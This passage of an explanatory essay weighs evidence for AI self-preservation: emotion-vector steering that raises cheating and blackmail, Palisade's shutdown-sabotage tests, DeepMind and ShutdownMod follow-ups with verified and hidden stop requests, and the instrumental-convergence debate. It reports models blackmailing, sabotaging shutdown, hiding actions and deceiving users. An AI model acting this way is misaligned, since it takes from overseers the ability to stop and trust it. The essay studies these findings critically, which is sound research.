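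Amplifying the "desperate" vector in such tasks raised the rate of cheating from about 5 per cent to about 70 per cent, while amplifying "calm" lowered it. When the researchers suppressed "calm", the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters and open talk of cheating. When they amplified "desperate", it cheated about as much, but its reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. A model can therefore be influenced by such a pattern without sounding upset, and calm text from an agent is no better evidence about its internal activity than the Replit agent's talk of panic.

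The "desperate" vector can also precede sensible behaviour. In a long programming session, it became active when the model had used much of the text it was allowed to produce. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust points out in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* that the model's reasoning then turned to working efficiently through the remaining tasks. A person under time pressure might do the same.

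### Emotions or situations?

Several critics accept the steering results but doubt that the vectors represent emotions. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think the vectors represent the concepts of emotions. In people, the neural pattern of fear varies between individuals and occasions, so a vector that is the same each time looks to them more like the meaning of the word "afraid" than like fear.

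This objection is weaker against a comparison with mice, whose flight depends on a circuit that neuroscientists can find in one animal after another. Goldenberg and Gross make a better point about what emotions do. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for the length of an episode, whereas Claude's network performs a calculation with the same structure for every word. They conclude that its emotion vectors change the output without reorganising the processing that produces it.

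A language model's structure is fixed, but its attention could still narrow, because the input determines how heavily the model draws on each earlier word. Researchers could test this by amplifying the "afraid" vector and measuring whether the model makes more use of the threatening parts of a text and less use of the rest. The experiments on blackmail and cheating measured only the model's behaviour, so they don't show whether its attention narrowed.

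In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) proposes that the model tracks features of its situation, such as how many options remain and whether anyone is watching. Stories about people with no options left usually describe desperation too. A vector extracted from such stories would therefore become active whenever the model ran out of options, even if it had no separate pattern for desperation.

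Peiris, who works at the University of Cambridge, draws on Anthropic's tests of a later and more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Desperation again rose during failed attempts and fell when the model found a shortcut. In one test, the model had to prove a statement that has no proof, and its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it presented a false proof. Peiris considers this odd for an emotion because the model had achieved nothing, but people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

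Her evidence from a different set of tests is stronger. Vectors for positive emotions made Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions, and vectors for negative emotions made it less likely. A vector for perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia. Their similar effects are easy to explain if both put the model into the kind of situation where people take care.

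A defender of functional emotions can reply that different unpleasant emotions also have different effects in people. Nervousness makes people careful and desperation makes them reckless, which fits the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Peiris answers that the theory becomes hard to refute if its defenders can name a different emotion for each new result.

She therefore suggests a test that could separate the two explanations. It would measure the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it had done, for example by writing code that erased itself. Anthropic examined these episodes with another method and found activity related to concealment, but did not report the emotion vectors. If those vectors did not change while the model was hiding its actions, the emotional explanation would not account for an important kind of misbehaviour. This would matter in practice because Anthropic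 suggests monitoring emotion vectors for early warning of dangerous behaviour.

### Imitation and the wish to stay alive

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, draws a much stronger conclusion from how these models learn. Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports a talk in which he called them "imitation humans". The people who wrote the training text want to stay alive, become rich, find a spouse and gain power. Russell thinks that systems trained to imitate them will probably acquire all the same objectives. He said we know that AI systems have a "very strong self-preservation instinct", and cited tests in which they had blackmailed the engineer about to switch them off.

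The usual objection is that portraying a motive differs from having one. A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone, and a model that predicts novels must be able to do something similar. The emotion vectors give this objection some support, because the "desperate" vector responded to the executive's fear of exposure as well as to Alex's coming replacement. Its activity therefore does not show that the model itself has anything at stake.

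Unlike a character in a novel, a desperate assistant portrayed by a model with access to someone's inbox can send a real threat. The victim is harmed whether the model has a drive to preserve itself or is completing a familiar kind of story, but the difference affects how widely we should expect the behaviour. If the model has such a drive, it should also act to preserve itself in settings that look nothing like a thriller, and changes of role or wording should make little difference. If it is completing a story, the behaviour should depend on details such as the affair and the seven-minute deadline.

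The blackmail tests show that a model can resort to serious misconduct when its role is under threat, but they do not show a very strong instinct. The unsteered model used blackmail in fewer than a quarter of runs, in scenarios that supplied both a threat and a means of removing it. Steering the model towards calm eliminated the behaviour, and the released version rarely showed it. Shutdown tests, which vary the instructions and the setting, examine whether models protect themselves more widely.

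Imitation also doesn't pass on every human objective equally. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a model trained on human text also represents hunger, tiredness and physical discomfort, but outside role-play, assistants seldom express these, while they express enthusiasm, concern and frustration all the time. One reason may be that an assistant often has tasks to complete but never eats. Russell is right that imitation can supply human motives, but post-training and the situations in which people use an assistant also influence which motives affect its behaviour.

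### The escape circuit and the "desperate" vector

The mouse's escape and the misconduct in Anthropic's tests give different answers to the four questions:

| Question | Mouse fleeing a shadow | Model resorting to blackmail or cheating |
|---|---|---|
| What stores the behaviour? | Connections in a midbrain circuit | Weights that produce a "desperate" pattern of activity |
| How did it get there? | Natural selection, then development | Pretraining on human text, then post-training |
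| What sets it off? | A dark shape that expands overhead | Text about a deadline, repeated failure or replacement |
| Whose purpose does it serve? | The mouse's survival | Neither the developer's nor the user's, and perhaps nobody's |

Panic in animals and its counterpart in language models are most alike in mechanism. In both, internal activity increases with the threat, and researchers have shown that this activity affects behaviour by changing it directly. Neuroscientists used light to activate neurons in the mouse's midbrain, and Sofroniew and colleagues added a vector to a language model's activations. Neither experiment measured a feeling, so LeDoux's distinction between a defensive circuit and the experience of fear applies to the model as well as the mouse, though mice are at least mammals, like humans, who can report fear.

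Alarm persists differently in mice and language models. In the mouse, neurons in the colliculus excite one another, which prolongs the signal. Sofroniew's team found no lasting activity of this kind in Claude, but the words a model has already written remain in its input and affect what it writes next. This may be why Gemini's alarm lasted for long stretches of its game.

The triggers also differ. The mouse reacts to size, darkness and speed, whereas a single digit in a sentence about painkillers was enough to change the model's "afraid" vector, because training had linked the dose to its consequences. The model's responses also vary more. A frightened mouse mostly runs or freezes, but the "desperate" pattern preceded blackmail in one setting, cheating in another and more efficient work in a third.

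The two responses differ most in origin and purpose. The mouse's response exists because it protected the mouse's ancestors, while the model's exists because it helped to predict what people write, whether or not the people in the text survived. Running may save the mouse's life. Successful blackmail would have kept a fictional email assistant in its job, but the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were never in danger.

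## Language models that interfere with their own shutdown

The blackmail test combined the threat of replacement with an affair, a deadline and a victim. Palisade Research, an American AI safety organisation, used a much simpler scenario. It gave language models simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on with the problems.

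### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

Palisade reported its first results in 2025. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*. Palisade researchers Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish later published *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, a larger study of 13 models. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that this study included more than 100,000 runs.

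The philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes the design of Palisade's experiment in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A model had to run a command to receive each new problem. Partway through, it received a warning that running the command again would start a shutdown. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems, so writing about survival alone did not count.

The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Palisade then varied the instruction, with these results for Grok 4:

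| Instruction about shutdown | Runs in which Grok 4 resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Allow it (in the user's message) | 72% |
| Allow it (in the system prompt) | 97% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Give it priority over literally any other instruction | 2% |

The figures for no instruction and for the system prompt come from News Ghana, and the others come from Thorstad. The 97 per cent figure is odd because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more authority than a user's message.

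Thorstad does not find the high starting rates surprising, because Palisade had given the models a task and no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also points out that the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came largely from one of the 13 models, and that no run involved significant harm.

### Google DeepMind's clearer instructions

Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, investigated whether the models were trying to survive or were unsure which instruction to follow. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes their tests in a close copy of Palisade's setting. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately after the warning, which would let the shutdown happen. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

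| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93 per cent of runs, because it often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, which Palisade would not have counted as resistance.

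With the last three versions, o3 and the smaller o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. No failures in 1,000 runs is strong evidence, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried both in their own setting. One difference may be that Google DeepMind's also explained how to comply. Gemini had sometimes done nothing after the warning, apparently because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown, so the new instructions told it to keep asking for problems.

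Gemini's written reasoning fits this explanation. In every run where it failed to comply despite the earlier instruction, it wrote that it had to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. In 89 per cent of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge.

One reader objected that the earlier instruction was clear enough, since a person who has agreed to let someone take their pen during a maths quiz does not hide the pen. One of the investigators replied that an escape room is a better comparison. Players who hear a voice announce that picking up the key will end the game early reasonably suspect that the puzzle is to get round the announcement. The problems were trivially easy and the warning was dramatic, so Gemini had some reason to treat the warning the same way.

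### Self-preservation as a means to an end

The models may also have had a reason to resist that requires neither confusion nor an instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system will tend to protect itself because it can achieve very little once it has stopped running. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalised this, arguing that some things, such as survival, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Survival is then an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues only because it helps achieve another goal.

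Suppose an agent has ten tasks worth one point each and cares only about points. Its operator wants to shut it down after the fifth. The agent ends with 5 points if it allows this and can reach 10 if it prevents it. It will therefore prevent the shutdown, although it does not value running for its own sake. Even if prevention works only 60 per cent of the time, the agent can expect 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 8 points, still more than 5.

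Now suppose the agent also values obeying a shutdown request, and that prevention always works:

| Value of obeying | Points if it allows shutdown | Points if it prevents shutdown | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Prevent |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | Prevent |
| 6 | 11 | 10 | Allow |

The agent complies when obeying is worth more to it than the remaining tasks, which are worth 1 point each. With five tasks left, obeying must be worth more than 5 points, and with one left, more than 1 point. Once the agent has finished all ten, any preference for obeying is enough.

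Thorstad uses this possibility of competing goals against the instrumental argument. Even if survival would help an agent achieve one goal, the agent may not try to survive, because other goals, such as respecting what people want, may count against doing so. To predict that an agent will resist shutdown, someone has to specify its goals and how much weight each one has.

Thorstad examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can affect the chance that somebody presses its shutdown button. Thornley proves that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. But one of his assumptions is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has interfered with the button. In the example above, this means setting the value of obeying at 0. Thorstad's counterexample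 is his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks.

### When staying on no longer helps

An instinct and an instrumental goal can produce the same behaviour, but an instrumental goal should disappear along with the goal it served, while an instinct persists even when the behaviour is no longer useful. A goose retrieving an egg, for example, keeps drawing back her bill after the egg has gone.

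The worked example can include an instinct as an extra value that the agent places on remaining switched on. The agent then complies only if it values obeying more than the remaining tasks and staying on combined. Once it has finished the tasks, it complies if it values obeying more than staying on.

In the last version of Google DeepMind's test, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini had already submitted their answers, so running for longer would not have helped with the maths. All three let the shutdown happen every time. This is what the instrumental explanation predicts, and it counts against a strong survival instinct. The models could still place some value on staying on, because they had been instructed to shut down and obeying may have mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also say that their results leave room for a mild preference for staying on. A more sensitive test would let a model that has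 finished its work choose between ending the session and leaving it running, with no instruction either way.

However, TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports another Palisade result, in which models resisted shutdown more often when a message told them they would "never run again" afterwards. The number of unsolved problems was the same with or without that message, so the models might have resisted more because they valued staying on. But after an ordinary shutdown, someone could restart the model and let it finish the task. A permanent shutdown prevents that, so the message may also have made the shutdown worse for the task. Repeating the comparison after the model has submitted its answers would rule out this explanation.

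*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* points out that models in the blackmail test sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced only the threat of replacement, without a conflict over goals. Those runs fit an instinct better than the maths results do, although the fictional company and its secrets could still have suggested a story to the models.

Readers of Google DeepMind's post disagreed about how reassuring the instrumental explanation is. One of the investigators distinguished between a model that avoids shutdown to finish its current task and one with a general tendency to self-preservation that carries over from task to task. He thought the first was much easier to manage, because a developer can tell the model that certain limits take priority over its task. His critic replied that a model is nearly as dangerous if it concludes anew in every session that shutdown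 would stop it from finishing its task. They disagree about whether clear instructions will keep working as models take on longer tasks.

### Requests to stop during coding work

The models in those experiments date from 2025. In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues published *ShutdownMod*, which tested seven newer models. They took recordings of AI agents at work, inserted a request to stop at various points, and let a model respond as if the work were its own. Some recordings came from two standard collections of tasks, one of software bugs and the other of command-line jobs. Others came from real programmers' sessions with an AI agent.

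The requests resembled interruptions at work. One was a plain instruction to stop, while others mentioned an emergency elsewhere or a budget that had nearly run out. The model could stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from its authorised operator. The seven models each received six requests at ten positions in 150 tasks or sessions, which produced 63,000 responses in total.

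The models usually stopped when asked. They failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on the bugs, 3.6 per cent on the command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in the programmers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also tried the requests without giving the models any way to check them. In another test, they hid one kind of request in files that a model read while working, and the correct response was to carry on.

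| Model | Non-compliance on bugs | Non-compliance on command-line tasks | The same tasks, with no signature check | Stopped by a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
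| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 is the clearest example of why a refusal to stop need not be self-preservation. It ignored nearly a quarter of the requests to stop that it could not verify, but none on the same tasks when the requests had a signature it could check. It also ignored 31 of 32 hidden requests, a trick an attacker might use. A model trying to keep running no matter what would not have complied just because a request was signed. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped when its operator asked, but it also obeyed most requests from impostors.

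Doubt about the request does not explain all of the non-compliance. In the programmers' sessions, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine. Some of these look like misunderstandings, since in 18.5 per cent of non-compliant responses in that setting the model agreed to stop but selected the option for a delay. In others, the model gave unfinished work as the reason. Kimi verified one request and still asked for a delay because it had fixed the bug but not yet submitted the fix. After a warning about the budget, it wrote "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

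On the bug-fixing tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end. A bug fix may be worth nothing until the agent submits it. If so, an agent that stops just before submitting loses everything, when it would almost certainly have succeeded by continuing, so the instrumental argument predicts more resistance near the end. With ten tasks worth a point each, the same argument would predict a fall, because the agent has less left to gain as it completes them. The other settings did not show this rise. Non-compliance peaked in the middle on the command-line tasks and stayed roughly level in the programmers' sessions.

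Grok 4.6's low rates are not directly comparable with the 72 to 97 per cent for Grok 4, because Palisade gave its models a shutdown mechanism they could interfere with, whereas Biyani and colleagues blocked every command and recorded only the response. They acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would look fully compliant in their test. They also studied only goals that came from the prompt, not goals a model might have acquired in training. Current models usually stop when a verified operator asks them to, but these tests do not show whether the same models would interfere with a shutdown mechanism.

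### Survival in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested language models without assigning them a task, which removed the most obvious instrumental reason to stay alive. The models controlled agents on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still, gained 50 by reaching a food source, and died if it ran out. It could also share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt contained no instruction to survive.

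In the harshest version, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half. Before one attack, an agent wrote that it had to "take immediate action to preserve my existence". The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of runs. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that pretraining on human text gives models survival-oriented habits, and that larger models are more aggressive. Their results do not support the second claim very well, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

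Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. (The paper's text and table give different figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash.) They suggest that GPT-4o had been responding to a real threat, which the sentence removed. But every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six runs per condition, with GPT-4o's attacks falling from five to one. If six attacks were spread at random over twelve runs, a split at least that uneven between the two conditions would occur about 8 per cent of the time.

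The attacks seem to pass the persistence test, because the agents had no task that survival would help them complete. But the prompt gave them something close to a goal. It described how an agent dies, listed killing as a way to get energy, and displayed the agent's age as "steps survived". A person given those rules would probably assume that the aim was to survive as long as possible.

Another experiment did assign the model a task, which was to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. In one version it had to cross poison, and was warned that an agent stepping on it would "die soon". GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku went for the treasure every time when the path was safe, but in only a third of runs when there was poison. GPT-4o-mini fell from half of runs to a third. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went for it every time in both versions.

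The agents' refusal to cross the poison is the best evidence in any of these studies for something like an instinct, because an agent that stays out is certain to fail, so staying alive no longer helps with the task. But some of the agents may have been looking for a way round, as they often moved sideways at the edge. A warning about death may also work as an instruction to keep out, regardless of who would die. An experimenter could test this by making the poison destroy a worthless object instead of the agent. If the models still refused to cross, they would be responding to the warning rather than protecting themselves.

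### Competing explanations

Ambiguous instructions explain most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour in the maths test, since clearer instructions changed it completely. Ambiguity is a poor explanation for models that continued after verifying a request to stop.

The behaviour of those models fits better with the idea that training has rewarded them for finishing tasks. In reinforcement learning, an agent seldom scores well if it abandons a task halfway. Palisade's title attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks, and TRT World reports that Palisade suspects the final stages of training. A model trained this way need not reason about shutdown to keep working. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, 77 per cent of non-compliant responses did not stop, ask for a delay or refuse. In nearly all of these, the model carried on working. Comparing versions of one model from before and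 after reinforcement learning, as Soligo and colleagues did for distress in Gemma, would test this explanation directly. If it is right, the tendency to carry on should grow with the training.

In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry says he thinks dramatic tests elicit role-play. HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills members of its crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it, and pleads as the last astronaut removes its memory. In the version published by Human Progress, Boudry argues that language models are good at continuing a story, and that every detail of the blackmail test pointed towards blackmail. For example, colleagues in the emails mourned the model's coming replacement as if a friend were about to die.

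Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a test in which a chatbot appeared to copy itself to another server. The chatbot had been told to promote renewable energy at all costs, and a company email described how it could make the copy. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had summed up the result as "They want to survive like we do." When the magazine asked him whether Claude has a survival instinct, he answered in terms of subgoals, which is closer to Omohundro's argument than to a claim about instinct.

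Role-play may have contributed to the maths results, since Gemini often treated the task as a possible puzzle. It explains much less about a model trying to submit a bug fix, because that scenario has no villain and no deadline by which the model will be shut down.

Boudry also rejects the instrumental argument. A chess program tries to win, but it does not resist if someone unplugs it a move before checkmate. He thinks developers should give AI systems goals that apply only while the systems are running and that remain subject to further instructions. He would add a rule that any resistance reduces the reward to zero. In the worked example, preventing shutdown would then earn 0 points instead of 10, and the agent would comply.

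The chess program is a weak comparison, because it can only make chess moves and has no information about the plug. An agent that can run commands on its own computer may have both the information and the means. Palisade's results show that some language models will interfere with shutdown to finish a task, contrary to Boudry's claim that today's models are completely indifferent to it. Boudry's rule is a sensible aim for training, but writing it into a prompt did not reliably work for Grok 4.

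A learned drive is the remaining possibility. If staying on repeatedly helped a model earn reward, training might have strengthened a tendency to stay on that now persists even when the model has no task, much as a person can go on saving money after having enough. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. That study used questionnaires, so it measured what models wrote about shutdown, not what they would do. A learned drive could also account for the effect of "never run again" and for the agents that stayed out of the poison, but each of those results has a simpler explanation.

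Migliarini and colleagues designed a test that might detect such a drive without threatening the model. In the test, described in *Existential Indifference*, a model must judge whether a company should replace one AI system with another. The model is the system in use in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. The costs of switching are the same in both, so a model that exaggerates them in the first role and dismisses them in the second is favouring itself. The design is useful because the model's assigned task, giving sound advice, is the same in both roles.

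*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. A drive to protect itself would not explain why a chatbot protects a different model, but imitation of human loyalty or a general reluctance to destroy things could.

The evidence best supports a tendency to finish tasks, which unclear instructions and dramatic settings can strengthen. The models may also have a weak drive to stay on, but no experiment described here has isolated one.

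### What a rabbit keeps going

All these explanations rest on the assumption that staying on is something like staying alive for a model. The psychologist and neuroscientist Peter J. Marshall questions this in a 2026 article for The Conversation. He argues that a rabbit running from a fox and an AI system altering a shutdown script both do something that helps them to continue, but that continuing is not the same thing for each. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* and Dnes.bg's *Защо някои ИИ отказват да бъдат спрени* retell the article in Romanian and Bulgarian.

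A rabbit breathes, digests, repairs tissue and fights infection even when nothing is chasing it. These processes maintain the parts of the body that carry them out. For example, the gut lining absorbs food, and the rabbit uses that food to rebuild the lining every few days. The rabbit is alive only as long as these processes continue, so running from a fox protects something that was already under way.

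A running program does not rebuild itself. It uses electricity but does not make the chips it runs on, and answering questions does not change a language model's weights. When the program stops, the weights remain in storage, so an operator can restart it from the same file, which is impossible with a dead animal.

It is also unclear what a model with a survival drive would try to preserve. A shutdown in the maths test ended one running copy, while other copies of the same model went on answering other people. The warning that Gemini would be "wiped and replaced" threatened the model itself. Retraining would keep the model running but change its weights. A mouse that escapes a hawk saves its body, its memories and its life at once, so it never needed a separate instinct for each. The equivalents for a language model can be lost separately, so experimenters could test which of them it protects.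 A model that resists the end of a session but accepts the deletion of its weights is probably protecting its task. That explanation would be much harder to apply to a model that lets the session end but tries to save its weights.

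## The argument that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve

A popular argument concludes, without any experiments, that AI systems have no survival instinct. It holds that animals have one because natural selection produced it, and that AI systems never went through natural selection. Anthony Zador, the neuroscientist who described the genomic bottleneck, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American.

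### Zador and LeCun's reasoning

Zador and LeCun were responding to a fear familiar from films, that a sufficiently intelligent machine will do anything to survive, including taking control of humanity. Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. Animals pursue survival and reproduction because natural selection built these goals into their nervous systems as instincts.
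3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. AI systems therefore have no survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.
5. Without such an instinct, they have no drive to dominate people.

Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but do not make it want to fight. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our primate ancestors. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but cooperate without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans are also intelligent, but mostly live alone. Zador and LeCun conclude that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

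These animals are good evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but not that it can exist without a survival instinct, since an orangutan that never seeks power over other orangutans still flees from a tiger.

The weak point is the move to the fourth step. To conclude that AI systems have no survival instinct, Zador and LeCun need a further premise, that natural selection is the only possible source of self-protective behaviour. That premise is false, because a robot vacuum returns to its charger and a programmer gave it that behaviour. Flight is similar, since birds evolved wings but engineers found another way to make aeroplanes fly.

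They could reply that a docking rule is no threat because somebody chose it, but their argument would then need the premise that machines protect themselves only if natural selection or a designer makes them do so. They write that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". That is true, but a system can have a tendency it did not need to evolve.

### The coffee robot

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where several well-known researchers debated it. The exchange is available on *LessWrong* in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, who later described language models as "imitation humans", argued against the article's claim using the example of a robot that does not imitate humans.

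Russell's example is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent's actions change its situation and may earn a reward. The robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that switches off the human first. If the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of interruption is p, the robot can expect 1 − p points if it leaves the button alone and 1 point if it presses it. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button, however small p is, even though Russell gave the robot no survival instinct, hatred or desire for power.

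LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, such as a penalty for pressing the button. He compared omitting the penalty to building a car without brakes. If the penalty is c points, the robot's expected score from pressing is 1 − c, so it presses only when p, the chance of interruption, is greater than c. With a 1 per cent chance of interruption and a penalty of 1,000 points, it leaves the human alone.

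Russell was more worried about harms that designers fail to anticipate. LeCun had cited Facebook as an example of people correcting a bad objective, since it stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought the example supported his own side, because capable engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

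Zador doubted that attacking people would be the robot's best plan, because they might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. He compared the plan to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the obvious solution. He added that an all-powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid. Zador's alternative is less violent, but the robot would still be protecting itself without having evolved through natural selection.

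The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a different objection, telling Quanta Magazine that a person asked to fetch coffee does not start gathering resources and making sure that nobody can stop them. This is true of people, who have many concerns that matter more than the coffee. Russell defined his robot to have no other concerns, so his example shows that self-protection can arise from a goal, but not how often it will.

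LeCun accepted that self-preservation could arise as an instrumental goal, but thought it would be temporary. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, he wrote, it has no more reason to stay on. In later tests, Gemini and two OpenAI models allowed a shutdown after submitting their answers, which fits this prediction. He also thought that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than hardwired ones, citing orangutans, which do not try to dominate one another. But orangutans that find their own food may gain little from dominating others, so they are poor evidence of how strongly a useful instrumental goal would influence behaviour.

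By the end, the dispute had moved away from evolution. Zador agreed that giving machines the right values was an unsolved problem. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving it, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity. TurnTrout, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, complains that everyone failed to ask how probable it is, given the objectives an AI system is likely to have, that seeking power is the best plan or that the system will learn to seek it.

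LeCun also pointed out that the AI systems of 2019 learned in advance and then carried out their tasks without using their training objective, which was a reason to doubt that they would invent new ways to pursue it. Today's language-model agents do invent strategies, though for goals given in a prompt. His point is also a problem for his claim that people can control machines by editing their objectives, because a deployed language model contains no separate list of objectives to edit. Its developer usually has to change the training and then check how the new model behaves.

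### What training selects for

Zador and LeCun are right that language models did not go through natural selection. Yet in the same year Zador himself likened training to "supervised evolution". The two positions are compatible if training resembles evolution in some ways but does not select for survival. Comparing the processes shows how far that is true:

| | Natural selection | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
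|---|---|---|---|
| What succeeds? | Organisms that leave more offspring | Weights that predict text better | Weights that lead to higher scores |
| What happens after an error? | The organism may leave fewer offspring | The program adjusts the weights | The program makes similar attempts less likely |
| What carries over? | Genes, but very little that the animal learned | All the adjusted weights | All the adjusted weights |
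| When does survival matter? | In every generation, at least until reproduction | Never | When stopping early would lower the score |

A mouse that dies before it can breed leaves no offspring, however well it finds food, so natural selection favours staying alive in every generation. When a language model predicts a word badly, the training program adjusts its weights, and the same model goes on to the next piece of text. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, while whole systems face no pressure to survive.

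Reinforcement learning can nevertheless favour self-protection. Suppose an agent earns a point for completing a programming task, and in some attempts a monitoring program is about to stop it. If the agent can disable the monitor, it will earn more points in the attempts where it does, and training will make that action more likely without the agent ever having to die. If no training task includes such a threat, the agent learns nothing directly about shutdown from its score, though a general habit of finishing tasks might still affect how it responds to a threat.

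Boudry thinks that even an AI system's lies differ from an animal's because nothing is at stake for the system. A moth with misleading wing markings does not know that it is deceiving anyone, but its genes spread because the markings work. A deployed language model gains nothing comparable from a false statement. But training creates a similar feedback loop. If an agent earns a good score by falsely reporting success, training makes such reports more likely, whether or not they help the system to survive.

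### Wanting something other than offspring

The comparison with evolution can also support the opposite conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training often produces motives that the trainer did not intend. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people do not try to have as many as possible. They want sex but use contraception, and they want sweet food, which once signalled energy, but buy sweeteners that provide almost none.

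*Instrumental succession* (2026) calls reproduction the terminal goal of humans, the goal that their other goals serve. This describes what natural selection favoured better than it describes what people want. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AI training can produce a similar mismatch between what is selected for and what the system wants, Zador and LeCun cannot assume that intelligence will serve whatever goals people set. A desire to keep running might appear as a by-product of training even if nobody selected for it.

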